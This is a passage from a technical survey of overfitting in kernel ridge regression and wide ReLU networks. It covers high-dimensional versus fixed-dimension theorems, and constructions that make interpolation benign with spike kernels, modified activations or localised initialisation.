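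$$F_\ell^2\,\mathcal B(\psi,\zeta)+\big(F_{>\ell}^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2\big)\mathcal V(\psi,\zeta)+F_{>\ell}^2,\qquad \zeta=\frac{\rho+\sum_{k>\ell}\gamma_k}{\gamma_\ell} .$$

The functions $\mathcal B$ and $\mathcal V$ are the ones from the linear example, with $\psi$ in place of $n/d$. The part of the target that the kernel cannot learn acts as additional noise in the formula, so the test error can peak even when the labels have no noise.

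For the ReLU at $\ell=2$, the quadratic part of the kernel has weight $1/(2\pi)\approx0.159$ and the higher degrees have weight $1/4-1/(2\pi)\approx0.091$. With no explicit penalty, these weights give $\zeta=\pi/2-1\approx0.57$. The variance factor peaks at 0.33 when $\psi=1+\zeta$, or $n\approx0.79\,d^2$, so about a third of the noise variance reaches the predictions. At $n=d^{1.5}$, that share tends to zero as $d$ grows.

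Misiakiewicz's theorem assumes a positive explicit ridge and random coefficients for the part of the target of degree $\ell$ and above. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) derives an equivalent formula that also allows a ridge of zero, for a family of kernels that includes tangent kernels. It also assumes random high-degree coefficients and leaves the case of fixed targets open. In its formula, the peak grows without bound as the ridge becomes small compared with the degree-$\ell$ part of the kernel. A kernel with little weight above degree $\ell$ therefore has a tall peak at $n\approx d^\ell$.

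The ReLU kernel without a bias term departs from this pattern at higher degrees. It equals $t/4+t\arcsin(t)/(2\pi)$, and the second term is even in $t$, so the kernel has no terms of odd degree 3 or higher. The exact rates above assume that all the relevant degrees are present. Counting directions in the same way suggests that this kernel has no variance peak at $n\approx d^3$, and that its variance behaves like $d^2/n+n/d^4$ for $n$ between $d^2$ and $d^4$.

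These results at $n\approx d^\ell$ all concern infinite width. In *Eigenvalue distribution of the neural tangent kernel in the quadratic scaling*, Benigni and Paquette (2025) study a finite network at the interpolation threshold, where $n/(Nd)$ and $N/d$ both converge to constants. The sample size is then of order $d^2$, and the network has about as many parameters as samples, so both of Montanari and Zhong's conditions fail. Benigni and Paquette show that the limiting distribution of the kernel's eigenvalues is a Marchenko–Pastur law applied to a second distribution, which depends on the activation and the output weights. They do not derive a test error, and their smoothness condition on $\sigma'$ excludes the ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero.

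### Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others

Inputs uniform on a sphere vary equally in every direction, but real data such as images do not. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, take Gaussian inputs whose variance in the $j$-th direction is proportional to $j^{-a}$. When $a=0$ the variance is equal in every direction, and larger $a$ concentrates it in fewer directions. They apply the effective ranks to the inputs themselves. The rank $r_0$ grows like $d^{1-a}$ for $a<1$ and stays bounded as $d$ grows for $a>1$. For $a<1$ and a particular family of kernels, they show that $r_0$ determines how many samples learning requires.

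*Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) derives exact formulas for the bias and variance in the same setting. Its kernels are polynomials of fixed degree in the inner product, so the results do not cover the tangent kernel, though the same self-induced ridge appears.

For $a<1$, unequal variances make learning easier when the target depends mostly on the directions in which the inputs vary most. The target's degree-$m$ part then becomes learnable at about $d^{m(1-a)}$ samples, compared with $d^m$ for equal variances. With $a=0.25$, the quadratic part takes about $d^{1.5}$ samples instead of $d^2$.

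The variance due to noise still peaks at whole powers of $d$, but the peaks shrink as $a$ increases and disappear as $a$ approaches 1. Between the peaks, the variance still tends to zero, but more slowly once $a$ exceeds $1/2$. At $n=d^{1.5}$, it falls like $d^{-1/2}$ for every $a$ up to $1/2$ and like $d^{-1/6}$ for $a=0.75$. With $d=1000$ and constants ignored, these rates give about 0.03 and 0.32. Overfitting is therefore still benign in the limit, but the variance may be far from zero at realistic dimensions.

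For $a>1$ the variance of the interpolator settles at a positive constant as the sample grows, so more data does not remove the effect of the noise. Rizzi and colleagues show that a fixed explicit ridge does. The self-induced ridge depends on the inputs being nearly perpendicular. Wortsman and Loureiro estimate the typical inner product between two inputs at about $1/\sqrt{R_0}$, up to logarithms. For $a>1$ the rank $R_0$ stays bounded, so the inner products do not shrink as $d$ grows, and for the kernel the inputs behave like data of fixed dimension. The high-degree part of the kernel matrix then keeps sizeable off-diagonal entries and no longer resembles a multiple of the identity.

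## Theorems for fixed input dimension

Interpolation with the tangent kernel is not benign when the input dimension $d$ stays fixed as the sample size $n$ grows. The typical distance between neighbouring training inputs is about $n^{-1/d}$, so they get closer together as $n$ grows, and the noise in one label affects predictions at all nearby inputs. Inputs that are close together also have almost identical rows in the kernel matrix, so its smallest eigenvalue falls to zero. The kernel therefore lacks the constant self-induced ridge that it has in the high-dimensional case.

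### Straight lines through noisy labels

The effect is easiest to compute for inputs on a line, with neighbouring labels joined by straight segments. At a fraction $u$ of the way from one training input to the next, the prediction contains the noise $(1-u)\varepsilon_i+u\,\varepsilon_{i+1}$. The variance of this noise is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ at a training input and half of that at the midpoint. Its average over the segment is

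$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\int_0^1\big((1-u)^2+u^2\big)\,du=\tfrac23\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

The result does not depend on the length of the segment, so it is the same for evenly spaced and random inputs, and for every $n$. More data make the segments shorter, but each prediction still depends on only two noisy labels.

The target itself contributes little error. With 101 equally spaced inputs on $[0,1]$ and the target $\sin(2\pi x)$, joining noiseless labels with straight lines gives an error below 0.0005 everywhere. The excess risk therefore tends to two thirds of the noise variance, so the overfitting is tempered.

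In the plane, the analogous rule is linear on each triangle. It averages three labels and leaves half of the noise variance. In $d$ dimensions it averages $d+1$ labels and leaves $2/(d+2)$ of the noise variance, so the harm shrinks as the dimension grows but not as the sample size grows.

### Wide ReLU networks with one input

A wide ReLU network with a single input comes very close to the straight-line rule. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, proved this for $n$ equally spaced inputs on $[0,1]$. Their network has biases, starts from the zero function through paired initialisation, and trains all its weights by gradient flow. If it is wide enough, then with probability at least $1-C/n$ its output satisfies

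$$\sup_{x\in[0,1]}\big|f(x)-f_{\text{lines}}(x)\big|\le \frac{C'\sqrt{\log n}}{(n-1)^2}$$

at every time later than a constant times $n^2\log n$. Here $f_{\text{lines}}$ joins the labels by straight lines, and $C$ and $C'$ are constants. The theorem does not specify the necessary width. Since the gap vanishes as $n$ grows, the network's excess risk also approaches $\tfrac23\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for a smooth target.

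The straight lines arise because the kernel has a corner where its two inputs coincide. The fitted function can therefore bend sharply at training inputs but only gently between them. A Gaussian kernel has no such corner, and its interpolator curves visibly between training inputs.

The same network predicts well if training stops early. For targets of bounded RKHS norm, Lai and colleagues show that stopping at a time proportional to $n^{2/3}$ gives an excess risk of order $n^{-2/3}$, the best rate that any method can guarantee over such targets. With $n=1000$ and constants ignored, this stopping time is about 100, while the network reaches the straight-line fit only at a time of about 7 million. The kernel can therefore learn the target, and training for much longer worsens prediction because it fits the noise.

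### Making the kernel narrower

Using a narrower kernel does not make overfitting benign, even though noise does less harm when each label influences a smaller neighbourhood. The Laplace kernel $e^{-c|x-x'|}$ in one dimension shows why. Let $z$ be $c$ times the spacing between equally spaced inputs, so a larger $z$ means a narrower kernel. At a fraction $u$ of the way between two neighbours, the interpolator gives their labels the weights $\sinh(z(1-u))/\sinh z$ and $\sinh(zu)/\sinh z$. Averaging over $u$ gives the following values.

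| $z$ | Noise: share of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ in the excess risk | Constant target: share of its squared size missed |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.589 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.421 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.850 |

With a wide kernel, the fitted function reproduces the straight lines. With a very narrow kernel, it returns to zero between training inputs, which removes the target along with the noise. If the target and the noise are equally strong, the sum of the two shares is at least 0.50 and reaches this minimum near $z=2.5$.

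Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in any fixed odd dimension, even if one chooses $c$ after looking at the data. The inputs lie in the unit ball, with a density bounded above and away from zero. The target is smooth and not identically zero, and the noise is $+1$ or $-1$. With probability $1-O(1/\sqrt n)$, the excess risk is greater than a positive constant for all values of $c$ at once.

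Rakhlin and Zhai treat wide and narrow kernels separately in their proof. For wide kernels, with $c$ up to a multiple of $n^{1/d}$, the interpolator is smooth on the scale of the distance between neighbours. It differs from the target by exactly 1 at each training input, so it must also differ noticeably in a small ball around most of them. There are about $n$ such balls, each with volume of order $1/n$, so together they fill a fixed share of the input region. For narrow kernels, with larger $c$, the RKHS norm is close to the ordinary mean-square norm. The interpolator's squared size is then at most two thirds of the target's, so it misses part of the target. They assume odd $d$ for technical convenience and expect the result to hold in even dimensions too.

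Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, extended the result to a broad class of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, including the Gaussian and Cauchy kernels. They place the inputs on a regular grid on a circle, or on a product of circles in higher dimensions. On a grid of $n$ points, waves of frequency $i$, $i\pm n$, $i\pm2n$ and so on take identical values. The interpolator divides any signal at these points among all the matching frequencies, in proportion to the kernel's Fourier coefficients $G_k$. The noise therefore contributes exactly

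$$\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\sum_m G_{i+mn}^2}{\big(\sum_m G_{i+mn}\big)^2}$$

to the excess risk, where $m$ runs over all whole numbers.

The fraction equals 1 if a single frequency receives everything, and $1/k$ if $k$ frequencies share it equally. Noise is harmless only if it spreads over many frequencies. For coefficients proportional to the inverse square of the frequency, the fraction is $1-\tfrac23\sin^2(\pi i/n)$, and its average over $i$ is $2/3$, the same as for straight lines. A narrower kernel has flatter coefficients and spreads the noise more widely, but it also spreads the target in the same way.

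Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that interpolation with these kernels fails for every non-zero target with a square-integrable derivative, at any bandwidth, including an adaptive one. Their theorem applies to inputs on a grid, so it complements the Laplace theorem for random inputs.

Li and colleagues report that Buchholz (2022) proved a corresponding result for kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space. A Sobolev norm of order $m$ measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order $m$. The proof applies when $d/2<m<3d/4$. The Laplace kernel has $m=(d+1)/2$, which satisfies this condition for all $d\geq 3$, including the even dimensions that Rakhlin and Zhai left out.

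### Overfitting without exact interpolation

Training rarely reaches the exact minimum-norm interpolator, so one might hope that a nearby solution does better. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, show that it does not unless its norm is much larger. Their Theorem 1 covers every function $f$ in the RKHS that meets two conditions:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le(1-c_{\text{fit}})\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2,\qquad \|f\|_{\mathcal H}\le C_{\text{norm}}\,\|\hat f\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

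The first condition requires the training error to be below the noise level by a fixed fraction, which can be as small as 1%. The second requires the norm of $f$ to be within a constant factor of the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat f$. For large enough $n$, with probability $1-O(1/n)$, every function that meets both conditions has excess risk at least $c\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for some $c>0$.

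The theorem assumes a Sobolev kernel in Buchholz's range, Gaussian noise and a smooth, non-zero target that vanishes near the boundary of the input region. It also assumes that the input density is bounded above and away from zero.

The proof first shows that no small group of labels can account for a fixed share of the total noise. A function that fits such a share must therefore differ from the target by a constant amount at order $n$ training inputs. The norm condition limits how quickly this difference can shrink away from each input, so the function still differs from the target by a constant amount on a surrounding region of volume of order $1/n$. Together, these regions cover a constant share of the input region.

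A rough calculation shows how a bound on the norm limits how narrow the spikes can be. A spike of height 1 and width $r$ occupies a volume of order $r^d$, and each derivative multiplies its size by $1/r$, so its squared Sobolev norm is of order $r^{d-2m}$. If each of $n$ spikes is as wide as the spacing $n^{-1/d}$, the total is of order $n^{2m/d}$, the same order as the minimum squared norm. Shrinking the width by a factor $\delta<1$ multiplies the total by $\delta^{-(2m-d)}$. A bound on the norm therefore keeps $\delta$ away from zero, and the spikes distort the fitted function on a fraction of about $\delta^d$ of the input region.

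For the excess risk to vanish, $\delta$ must tend to zero and the ratio of the interpolant's norm to the minimum norm must tend to infinity. Minimum-norm interpolation can produce such functions if the kernel changes with $n$, but not if it is a fixed Sobolev kernel.

### Tangent kernels on the sphere

The tangent kernel's eigenvalues decay at a rate that depends on $p$, the number of dimensions the inputs fill. In $d$-dimensional space, $p$ equals $d$ for a solid region and $d-1$ for a sphere.

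Theorem 4 of Haas and colleagues applies to ReLU tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any fixed depth from two layers upwards, for $p\ge2$. The inputs lie on part of a sphere, again with a density bounded above and away from zero. Kernel gradient flow and ridge regression meet the norm condition with $C_{\text{norm}}=1$ for any stopping time or penalty, so only the condition on the training error remains. If the training error is below the noise level by a fixed fraction, with a probability that does not shrink to zero, the excess risk cannot tend to zero, even when training stops just short of exact interpolation.

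The networks in this theorem have trainable biases that start at zero. Without biases, the two-layer ReLU kernel lacks most spherical harmonics of odd degree, so its RKHS is not a full Sobolev space and the theorem does not apply directly. Training the biases adds a term to the kernel that supplies the missing harmonics.

Theorem 6 reaches a similar conclusion for more kernels. It covers any kernel on the whole sphere that depends only on the inner product and whose RKHS is a Sobolev space of any order $m>p/2$. The noise need not be Gaussian, and its variance may change with the input as long as it stays above some $\sigma_\varepsilon^2>0$. The expected excess risk is then at least $c\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for every $n$, if the training time is at least of order $n^{2m/p}$ and the ridge parameter $\lambda$ is at most of order $n^{-2m/p}$. The proof writes a lower bound as an average of $n$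 terms, one per eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, and shows that enough of these terms are bounded away from zero. Unlike Theorem 1, Theorem 6 bounds only the average over samples and applies only to gradient flow and ridge regression.

The kernel's eigenvalues also decay with exponent $a=2m/p$, so $\lambda_i\approx i^{-a}$. For the ReLU tangent kernel, $a=(p+1)/p$. With $p=1$ this gives a time of order $n^2$, which agrees with Lai and colleagues up to the logarithm.

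Li and colleagues give the excess risk along the whole training path for kernels with this decay, under a further regularity condition. At time $t=n^\theta$ with $\theta<a$, it is of order

$$n^{-s\theta}+n^{-(1-\theta/a)},$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness of the target, as in the previous section. The first term is the bias, which falls during training, and the second is the variance, which rises. Once $\theta$ reaches $a$, the excess risk no longer falls like any power of $n$. For one input and $s=1$, the two terms balance at $\theta=2/3$, which gives the early-stopping rate of Lai and colleagues.

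### How much of the noise remains

The lower bounds prove that some harm remains, but they do not give its size, and Haas and colleagues note that their method does not easily show how the constant depends on dimension. Mallinar and colleagues give a value by a less rigorous route. They start from an approximate formula for the test error of kernel regression. It assigns each eigenfunction a score

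$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\nu},\qquad\text{with }\nu\text{ chosen so that }\sum_i L_i=n .$$

A score near 1 means that the interpolator learns that component of the target almost completely. For large $n$ the target contributes nothing to the error, and the test error approaches

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\;\sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

For $\lambda_i=i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, replacing the sums by integrals gives $\sum_iL_i^2\approx(1-1/a)\,n$. The test error is therefore $a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and the excess risk is

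$$(a-1)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

For the ReLU tangent kernel, label noise adds $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/p$ to the test error, which is half the noise variance at $p=2$, a tenth at $p=10$ and a hundredth at $p=100$. The overfitting is tempered in every fixed dimension but gets closer to benign as the dimension rises.

Overfitting is more harmful when the eigenvalues decay faster. The formula predicts catastrophic overfitting for the Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $i$. It predicts benign overfitting for the same slowly decaying, barely summable eigenvalues as in linear regression. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel in finite dimension with such slow decay.

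The formula treats the values of the kernel's eigenfunctions at random inputs as independent Gaussian variables. But the eigenfunctions are fixed functions of the same few coordinates, so their values are dependent, and this makes the formula inaccurate in one dimension. With $p=1$ and $a=2$, it predicts an excess risk of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which is 1.5 times the $\tfrac23\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ obtained by joining neighbouring data points with straight lines.

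The same gap appears for random inputs, so the regular grid does not cause it. The kernel $\min(x,x')$ on $[0,1]$ also has eigenvalues that decay like $i^{-2}$, and its minimum-norm interpolator joins the labels by straight lines wherever the inputs lie, so its excess risk is again $\tfrac23\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. In this case the formula gives the right type of overfitting and order of magnitude, but not the exact constant.

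Theorems 4 and 6 rule out benign overfitting, but they give only lower bounds on the error, so they cannot distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting. The formula predicts that the error stays finite for ReLU kernels with $p\ge2$, though here that prediction relies on the Gaussian approximation.

### The norm and time needed to fit noise

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, derived a limit that holds for any fixed, continuous kernel on the sphere, whatever its eigenvalues. Let $K_{\max}$ be the largest value of $K(x,x)$, and let $B^2$ bound the expected squared RKHS norm of the fitted function. Their Proposition 3.2 gives

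$$\mathbb E[\text{training error}]\;\ge\;\sigma_\varepsilon^2-2B\,\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{K_{\max}}{n}} .$$

To fit a fixed share of the noise, $B$ must therefore grow at least like $\sqrt n$.

The proof uses the function $U=\sum_i\varepsilon_iK(\cdot,x_i)$, a noise-weighted sum of the kernel functions at the training inputs. The noise terms are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish in expectation and the expected squared norm of $U$ is at most $nK_{\max}\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. A fitted function $f$ can lower the expected training error below $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ by at most $\tfrac2n\mathbb E\langle f,U\rangle$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this inner product by the product of the norms of $f$ and $U$, which gives the result.

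If $K_{\max}=1/2$, as it is for the ReLU kernel without biases on the unit sphere, reducing the training error from $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/2$ requires an expected squared norm of at least $n\sigma_\varepsilon^2/8$. Fitting a target of fixed norm does not require the norm to grow with $n$, so when $n$ is large, almost all of an interpolator's norm comes from fitting noise.

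A similar limit applies to training time. Park and colleagues show that when gradient flow starts from zero and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$, the squared norm at time $t$ is at most $t$. The expected time to fit a fixed share of the noise is therefore at least of order $n$, even if one chooses the stopping time after looking at the data.

The bound has the right order when the dimension grows, because the relevant eigenvalues of the kernel matrix stay near the self-induced ridge $v$ and fitting the noise requires a squared norm of about $n\sigma_\varepsilon^2/v$. In fixed dimension the smallest eigenvalues shrink, and both the squared norm and the time grow like $n^a$, with $a>1$. For a ReLU network with one input and 1000 samples, the general bound is of order 1000, while the actual requirement is of order a million. Fitting noise with a fixed kernel requires a norm of at least order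 $\sqrt n$, but this does not determine whether the overfitting is benign.

Park and colleagues also list recent obstructions to benign overfitting in fixed dimension for Gaussian kernels with varying bandwidth, interpolators whose Sobolev norm is close to the minimum, and minimum-norm ReLU networks with one input. They mention one exception, in linear inverse problems, where the labels are noisy measurements of a transformed version of the unknown function. If the transformation smooths the function, kernel interpolation can be benign even in fixed dimension.

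### Fixed and growing dimension together

These theorems are consistent with the benign results for growing dimension because they take the limit with $p$ fixed. For each fixed $p$, the excess risk of the ReLU tangent kernel stays above some positive multiple of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Mallinar and colleagues' formula puts that multiple at about $1/p$, so it can shrink to zero as the dimension grows.

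The benign results need $n$ to lie far above $M_\ell$, the number of degree-$\ell$ polynomials, and far below $M_{\ell+1}$. When $d$ is fixed, no large $n$ meets both conditions, because the ratio $M_{\ell+1}/M_\ell$ tends to 1 as $\ell$ grows. On a sphere in 10 dimensions, $M_1=10$ and $M_2=54$, a ratio of 5.4, while $M_{10}=68{,}068$ and $M_{11}=119{,}340$, a ratio of about 1.75. A sample size of 100,000 lies between the last two values but is not far from either. As $n$ grows at fixed $d$, the degrees with about $n$ polynomials each are neither fully learned nor able to act as a ridge.

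The spacing between inputs, which scales as $n^{-1/d}$, leads to the same conclusion. With 10,000 inputs, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.01 for $d=2$ but 0.99 for $d=1000$. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that $n^{1/d}$, the number of grid points per dimension, stays bounded when $d$ grows faster than $\log n$. The kernel then doesn't have to keep narrowing to limit the noise, so it can stay wide enough to learn the target.

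In 1000 dimensions, halving the spacing between inputs would take about $10^{301}$ times as many samples. The growing-dimension theorems are therefore more relevant at any realistic sample size when the inputs fill that many dimensions. If the inputs lie near a surface of only a few dimensions, the spacing shrinks quickly as the sample grows, and the fixed-dimension theorems are more relevant even when each input has thousands of coordinates.

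## Theorems on changed activations and initialisations

Interpolation can be benign in fixed dimension if the kernel sharpens appropriately as the sample grows. The constructions that succeed add a narrow kernel to a smooth one. The smooth kernel learns the target, and the narrow kernel fits the residual at each training input. Narrowing a single kernel fails because it removes the target along with the noise. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, lists the theorems that rule out benign interpolation in fixed dimension. These theorems cover a single kernel that is either fixed or varies only in width, so they do not rule out the sum of a smooth and a narrow kernel.

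### A smooth kernel plus a narrow one

Take a smooth kernel $k_{\text{smooth}}$ and a narrow kernel $k_{\text{narrow}}$, which equals 1 when its two inputs coincide and is close to 0 once they are more than a small distance $a$ apart. Add them with a weight $r>0$ on the narrow one:

$$k(x,x')=k_{\text{smooth}}(x,x')+r\,k_{\text{narrow}}(x,x').$$

If all training inputs are more than $a$ apart, the matrix of the narrow kernel is nearly the identity. Writing $G$ for the matrix of the smooth kernel, we get

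$$K(X,X)\approx G+rI .$$

With $\beta=(G+rI)^{-1}y$, the minimum-norm interpolator is therefore approximately

$$\hat f(x)\approx k_{\text{smooth}}(x,X)\,\beta+r\,k_{\text{narrow}}(x,X)\,\beta .$$

The first term is the ridge regression predictor with the smooth kernel and penalty $\lambda=r/n$. At the training input $x_i$, the second term equals $r\beta_i$. Since $(G+rI)\beta=y$, we have $r\beta=y-G\beta$, so $r\beta_i$ is the residual of ridge regression at $x_i$. The interpolator is therefore the ridge regression predictor plus a spike at each training input that corrects this residual.

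The simplest case has a constant smooth kernel, $k_{\text{smooth}}=1$, which can learn only constant functions. Ridge regression then predicts $\sum_i y_i/(n+r)$ everywhere. With 100 samples, $r=10$ and a constant target $c$, the interpolator fits every noisy label exactly, and its excess risk away from the spikes is $0.0083\,c^2+0.0083\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The second term is the small amount of label noise that remains after averaging.

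The spikes do little harm if they are narrow enough. When the inputs fill $p$ dimensions, a spike of width $a$ covers about a fraction $a^p$ of the input region, so $n$ spikes cover about $na^p$. This tends to zero if $a$ is much smaller than the typical spacing $n^{-1/p}$. Keeping all the training inputs separated requires narrower spikes, because the closest of the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs is only about $n^{-2/p}$ apart. For 1000 inputs in the plane, the typical spacing is about 0.03 and the smallest is about 0.001, ignoring constants.

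In high dimension the self-induced ridge supplies the multiple of the identity. In fixed dimension the designer has to put it in by hand.

Haas and colleagues point out that a discontinuous kernel would do this perfectly. Let $k_{\text{narrow}}$ be 1 when its two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The interpolator then equals ridge regression everywhere except at the training inputs, so it has the same test error as long as no test input coincides with a training input. They use continuous narrow kernels because only those translate into an activation function.

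### Consistency and rates for kernels

Haas and colleagues prove that the excess risk of such an interpolator tends to zero in probability. Their Theorem 8 needs labels of finite variance and a smooth kernel whose RKHS can approximate every continuous function. The narrow part can be a Laplace kernel. If the input density is bounded, its width $\gamma$ must satisfy

$$\gamma\le\frac{n^{-(2+\alpha)/p}}{(9/4+\alpha/2)\ln n}$$

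for some $\alpha>0$, which puts it just below the distance between the closest inputs. The penalty must satisfy $\lambda\to0$ and $n\lambda^4\to\infty$, so it fades, but slowly. (Haas and colleagues use one letter for both $\lambda$ and the weight $r=n\lambda$. The conditions belong to $\lambda$, the penalty relative to the average squared error.)

The proof compares the interpolator with ridge regression on the smooth kernel alone. Under the theorem's conditions, the mean squared difference between the two is of order $1/n$ with high probability. Any consistency theorem for ridge regression then also applies to the interpolator.

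Convergence rates carry over too. Let the target lie in a Sobolev space of order $m^*$, let the smooth kernel have a Sobolev RKHS of a higher order $m>p/2$, and let the input density be bounded above and away from zero. With $\lambda$ of order $n^{-2m/(2m^*+p)}$ and slightly narrower spikes, the excess risk is at most of order

$$n^{-2m^*/(2m^*+p)}\log^2 n .$$

For $m^*>p/2$, no method can improve on this rate by more than the logarithmic factor. With inputs in the plane and a target of order 2, the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, up to logarithms. Haas and colleagues conclude that, with the right kernel, overfitting in itself neither helps nor harms prediction. The choice of $r$ still matters as much as the choice of penalty does in ordinary ridge regression, but with interpolation it is part of the kernel rather than the training objective.

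The result is compatible with their lower bound for fixed Sobolev kernels. Adding a narrower Laplace kernel to a Laplace kernel leaves the RKHS unchanged and gives an equivalent norm. If the lower bound covers the Laplace kernel, any one kernel in the sequence would therefore be inconsistent if it stayed fixed as $n$ grew. The bound does not rule out the sequence itself, because the constants relating the norms get worse without limit as the spikes sharpen. Haas and colleagues know of no rigorous proof that a single fixed kernel can interpolate consistently in fixed dimension, although the approximate formula of Mallinar and colleagues suggests that one with barely summable eigenvalues might.

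Even when average error is low, an adversary can make the model output a noisy label by moving a test input onto a nearby training input that has one. Haas and colleagues note that no method that interpolates noise can be robust to such changes.

### From a kernel to an activation function

A result about kernels applies to wide networks only if some network has the right tangent kernel. Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that one hidden layer is enough for a large class of kernels. Suppose the inputs have length one and the kernel depends only on their inner product $c$, with

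$$K(c)=\sum_{k\ge0}a_kc^k,\qquad a_k\ge0,\qquad \sum_{k\ge0} a_k<\infty .$$

By a classical theorem of Schoenberg, this class contains every continuous inner-product kernel that is valid on spheres of all dimensions. Each of them is the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network without biases, trained in both layers, whose activation is

$$\sigma(z)=\sum_{k\ge0}\pm\sqrt{\frac{a_k}{k+1}}\;h_k(z).$$

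Here $h_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$, scaled so that $\mathbb E\,h_k(z)^2=1$ for a standard normal $z$.

To prove this, write $\sigma=\sum_k b_kh_k$, and let $u$ and $v$ be standard normal variables with correlation $c$. Then $\mathbb E[h_k(u)h_k(v)]=c^k$, and $\mathbb E[h_j(u)h_k(v)]=0$ for $j\ne k$. Training the output weights therefore contributes $\mathbb E[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)]=\sum_k b_k^2c^k$ to the tangent kernel. Because $h_k'=\sqrt k\,h_{k-1}$, training the hidden weights contributes $c\,\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)\sigma'(v)]=\sum_k k\,b_k^2c^k$. The total is $\sum_k(k+1)b_k^2c^k$, and matching it to $K$ gives $b_k^2=a_k/(k+1)$. The kernel depends only on the squares of the $b_k$, so many activations that differ in the signs of these coefficients have the same kernel.

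Haas and colleagues apply this recipe to the narrow Gaussian kernel $e^{-|x-x'|^2/\gamma}$. On the unit sphere its coefficients are

$$a_k=e^{-2/\gamma}\,\frac{(2/\gamma)^k}{k!},$$

which are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean $2/\gamma$. A narrow kernel thus puts its weight on very high degrees. For $\gamma=1/5000$, the weight lies around degree 10,000. Simon and colleagues cut their series at degree 5 when they built activations for smoother kernels, and a cut at that point would miss the spike altogether.

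The choice of signs decides whether the activation is usable. If all signs are positive, it explodes exponentially for large $z$. If the signs alternate in pairs, two positive and then two negative, it is approximately a sine wave,

$$\sqrt\gamma\,\sin\!\big(\sqrt{2/\gamma}\;z+\pi/4\big).$$

The approximation is good when $|z|$ is much smaller than $1/\gamma$. Haas and colleagues add this wave to the ReLU. With $\gamma=1/5000$, the amplitude is 0.014 and the angular frequency is 100, so a plot of the activation looks almost the same as one of the plain ReLU.

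Such a small wave matters because the tangent kernel contains the derivative of the activation. The derivative of this wave swings between about $-1.4$ and $1.4$, more than the whole range of the ReLU's derivative. From Simon and colleagues' closed formulas for sine and cosine activations, the wave adds

$$\Big(c+\frac\gamma2\Big)\,e^{-(2/\gamma)(1-c)}$$

to the tangent kernel. This is almost exactly the narrow Gaussian kernel with weight $r=1$. It falls to about $1/e$ of its peak when two inputs are only $0.8°$ apart. The ReLU kernel with both layers trained also equals 1 when the inputs coincide, so about half of each diagonal entry now acts as a ridge. Cross terms between the ReLU and the wave change the diagonal by less than 1%.

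As $n$ grows, the wave has to oscillate faster. For the Gaussian spike, the frequency grows slightly faster than $n^{2/p}$ under Haas and colleagues' conditions. The added term has amplitude $\sqrt{r\gamma}$, which vanishes if $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough.

Adding two activations does not in general add their kernels. The activation for a sum of kernels has coefficients $\sqrt{(a_k+r\,a_k')/(k+1)}$, where $a_k$ and $a_k'$ are the weights of the smooth and narrow kernels at degree $k$. These coefficients differ from the sum of the separate activations' coefficients wherever both kernels have weight at the same degree. Haas and colleagues prove that, for two Gaussian kernels, the difference vanishes as the narrow kernel becomes narrower, because the two kernels' weights then lie at different degrees. The ReLU plus a sine is constructed the same way, but this proof does not cover it.

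Haas and colleagues prove consistency for kernel interpolators, so their guarantees apply at most to infinitely wide networks. They studied finite networks only in experiments.

### A ReLU network that starts with localised neurons

The tangent kernel depends on both the activation and the distribution of the initial weights. Park and colleagues keep the standard ReLU and obtain the narrow kernel by changing only the initialisation. They also prove their guarantee for trained networks of finite width.

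The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, so $p=d-1$, and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$. The network is

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N s_j\max(\langle w_j,x\rangle+b_j,\,0),$$

with fixed signs $s_j=\pm1$. Gradient flow trains the hidden weights and the biases, and paired initialisation makes the starting function zero. All biases start at $-1$. Each pair of neurons is of one of two kinds:

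- With probability $g$ it is global. Its weight vector is Gaussian, and it is active on a region of the sphere whose size varies and does not shrink with $n$.
- Otherwise it is local. Its weight vector is $C/(1-h)$, where $C$ is a uniformly random point on the sphere and $h=a^2/8$. It is active only on the spherical cap of radius $a/2$ around $C$.

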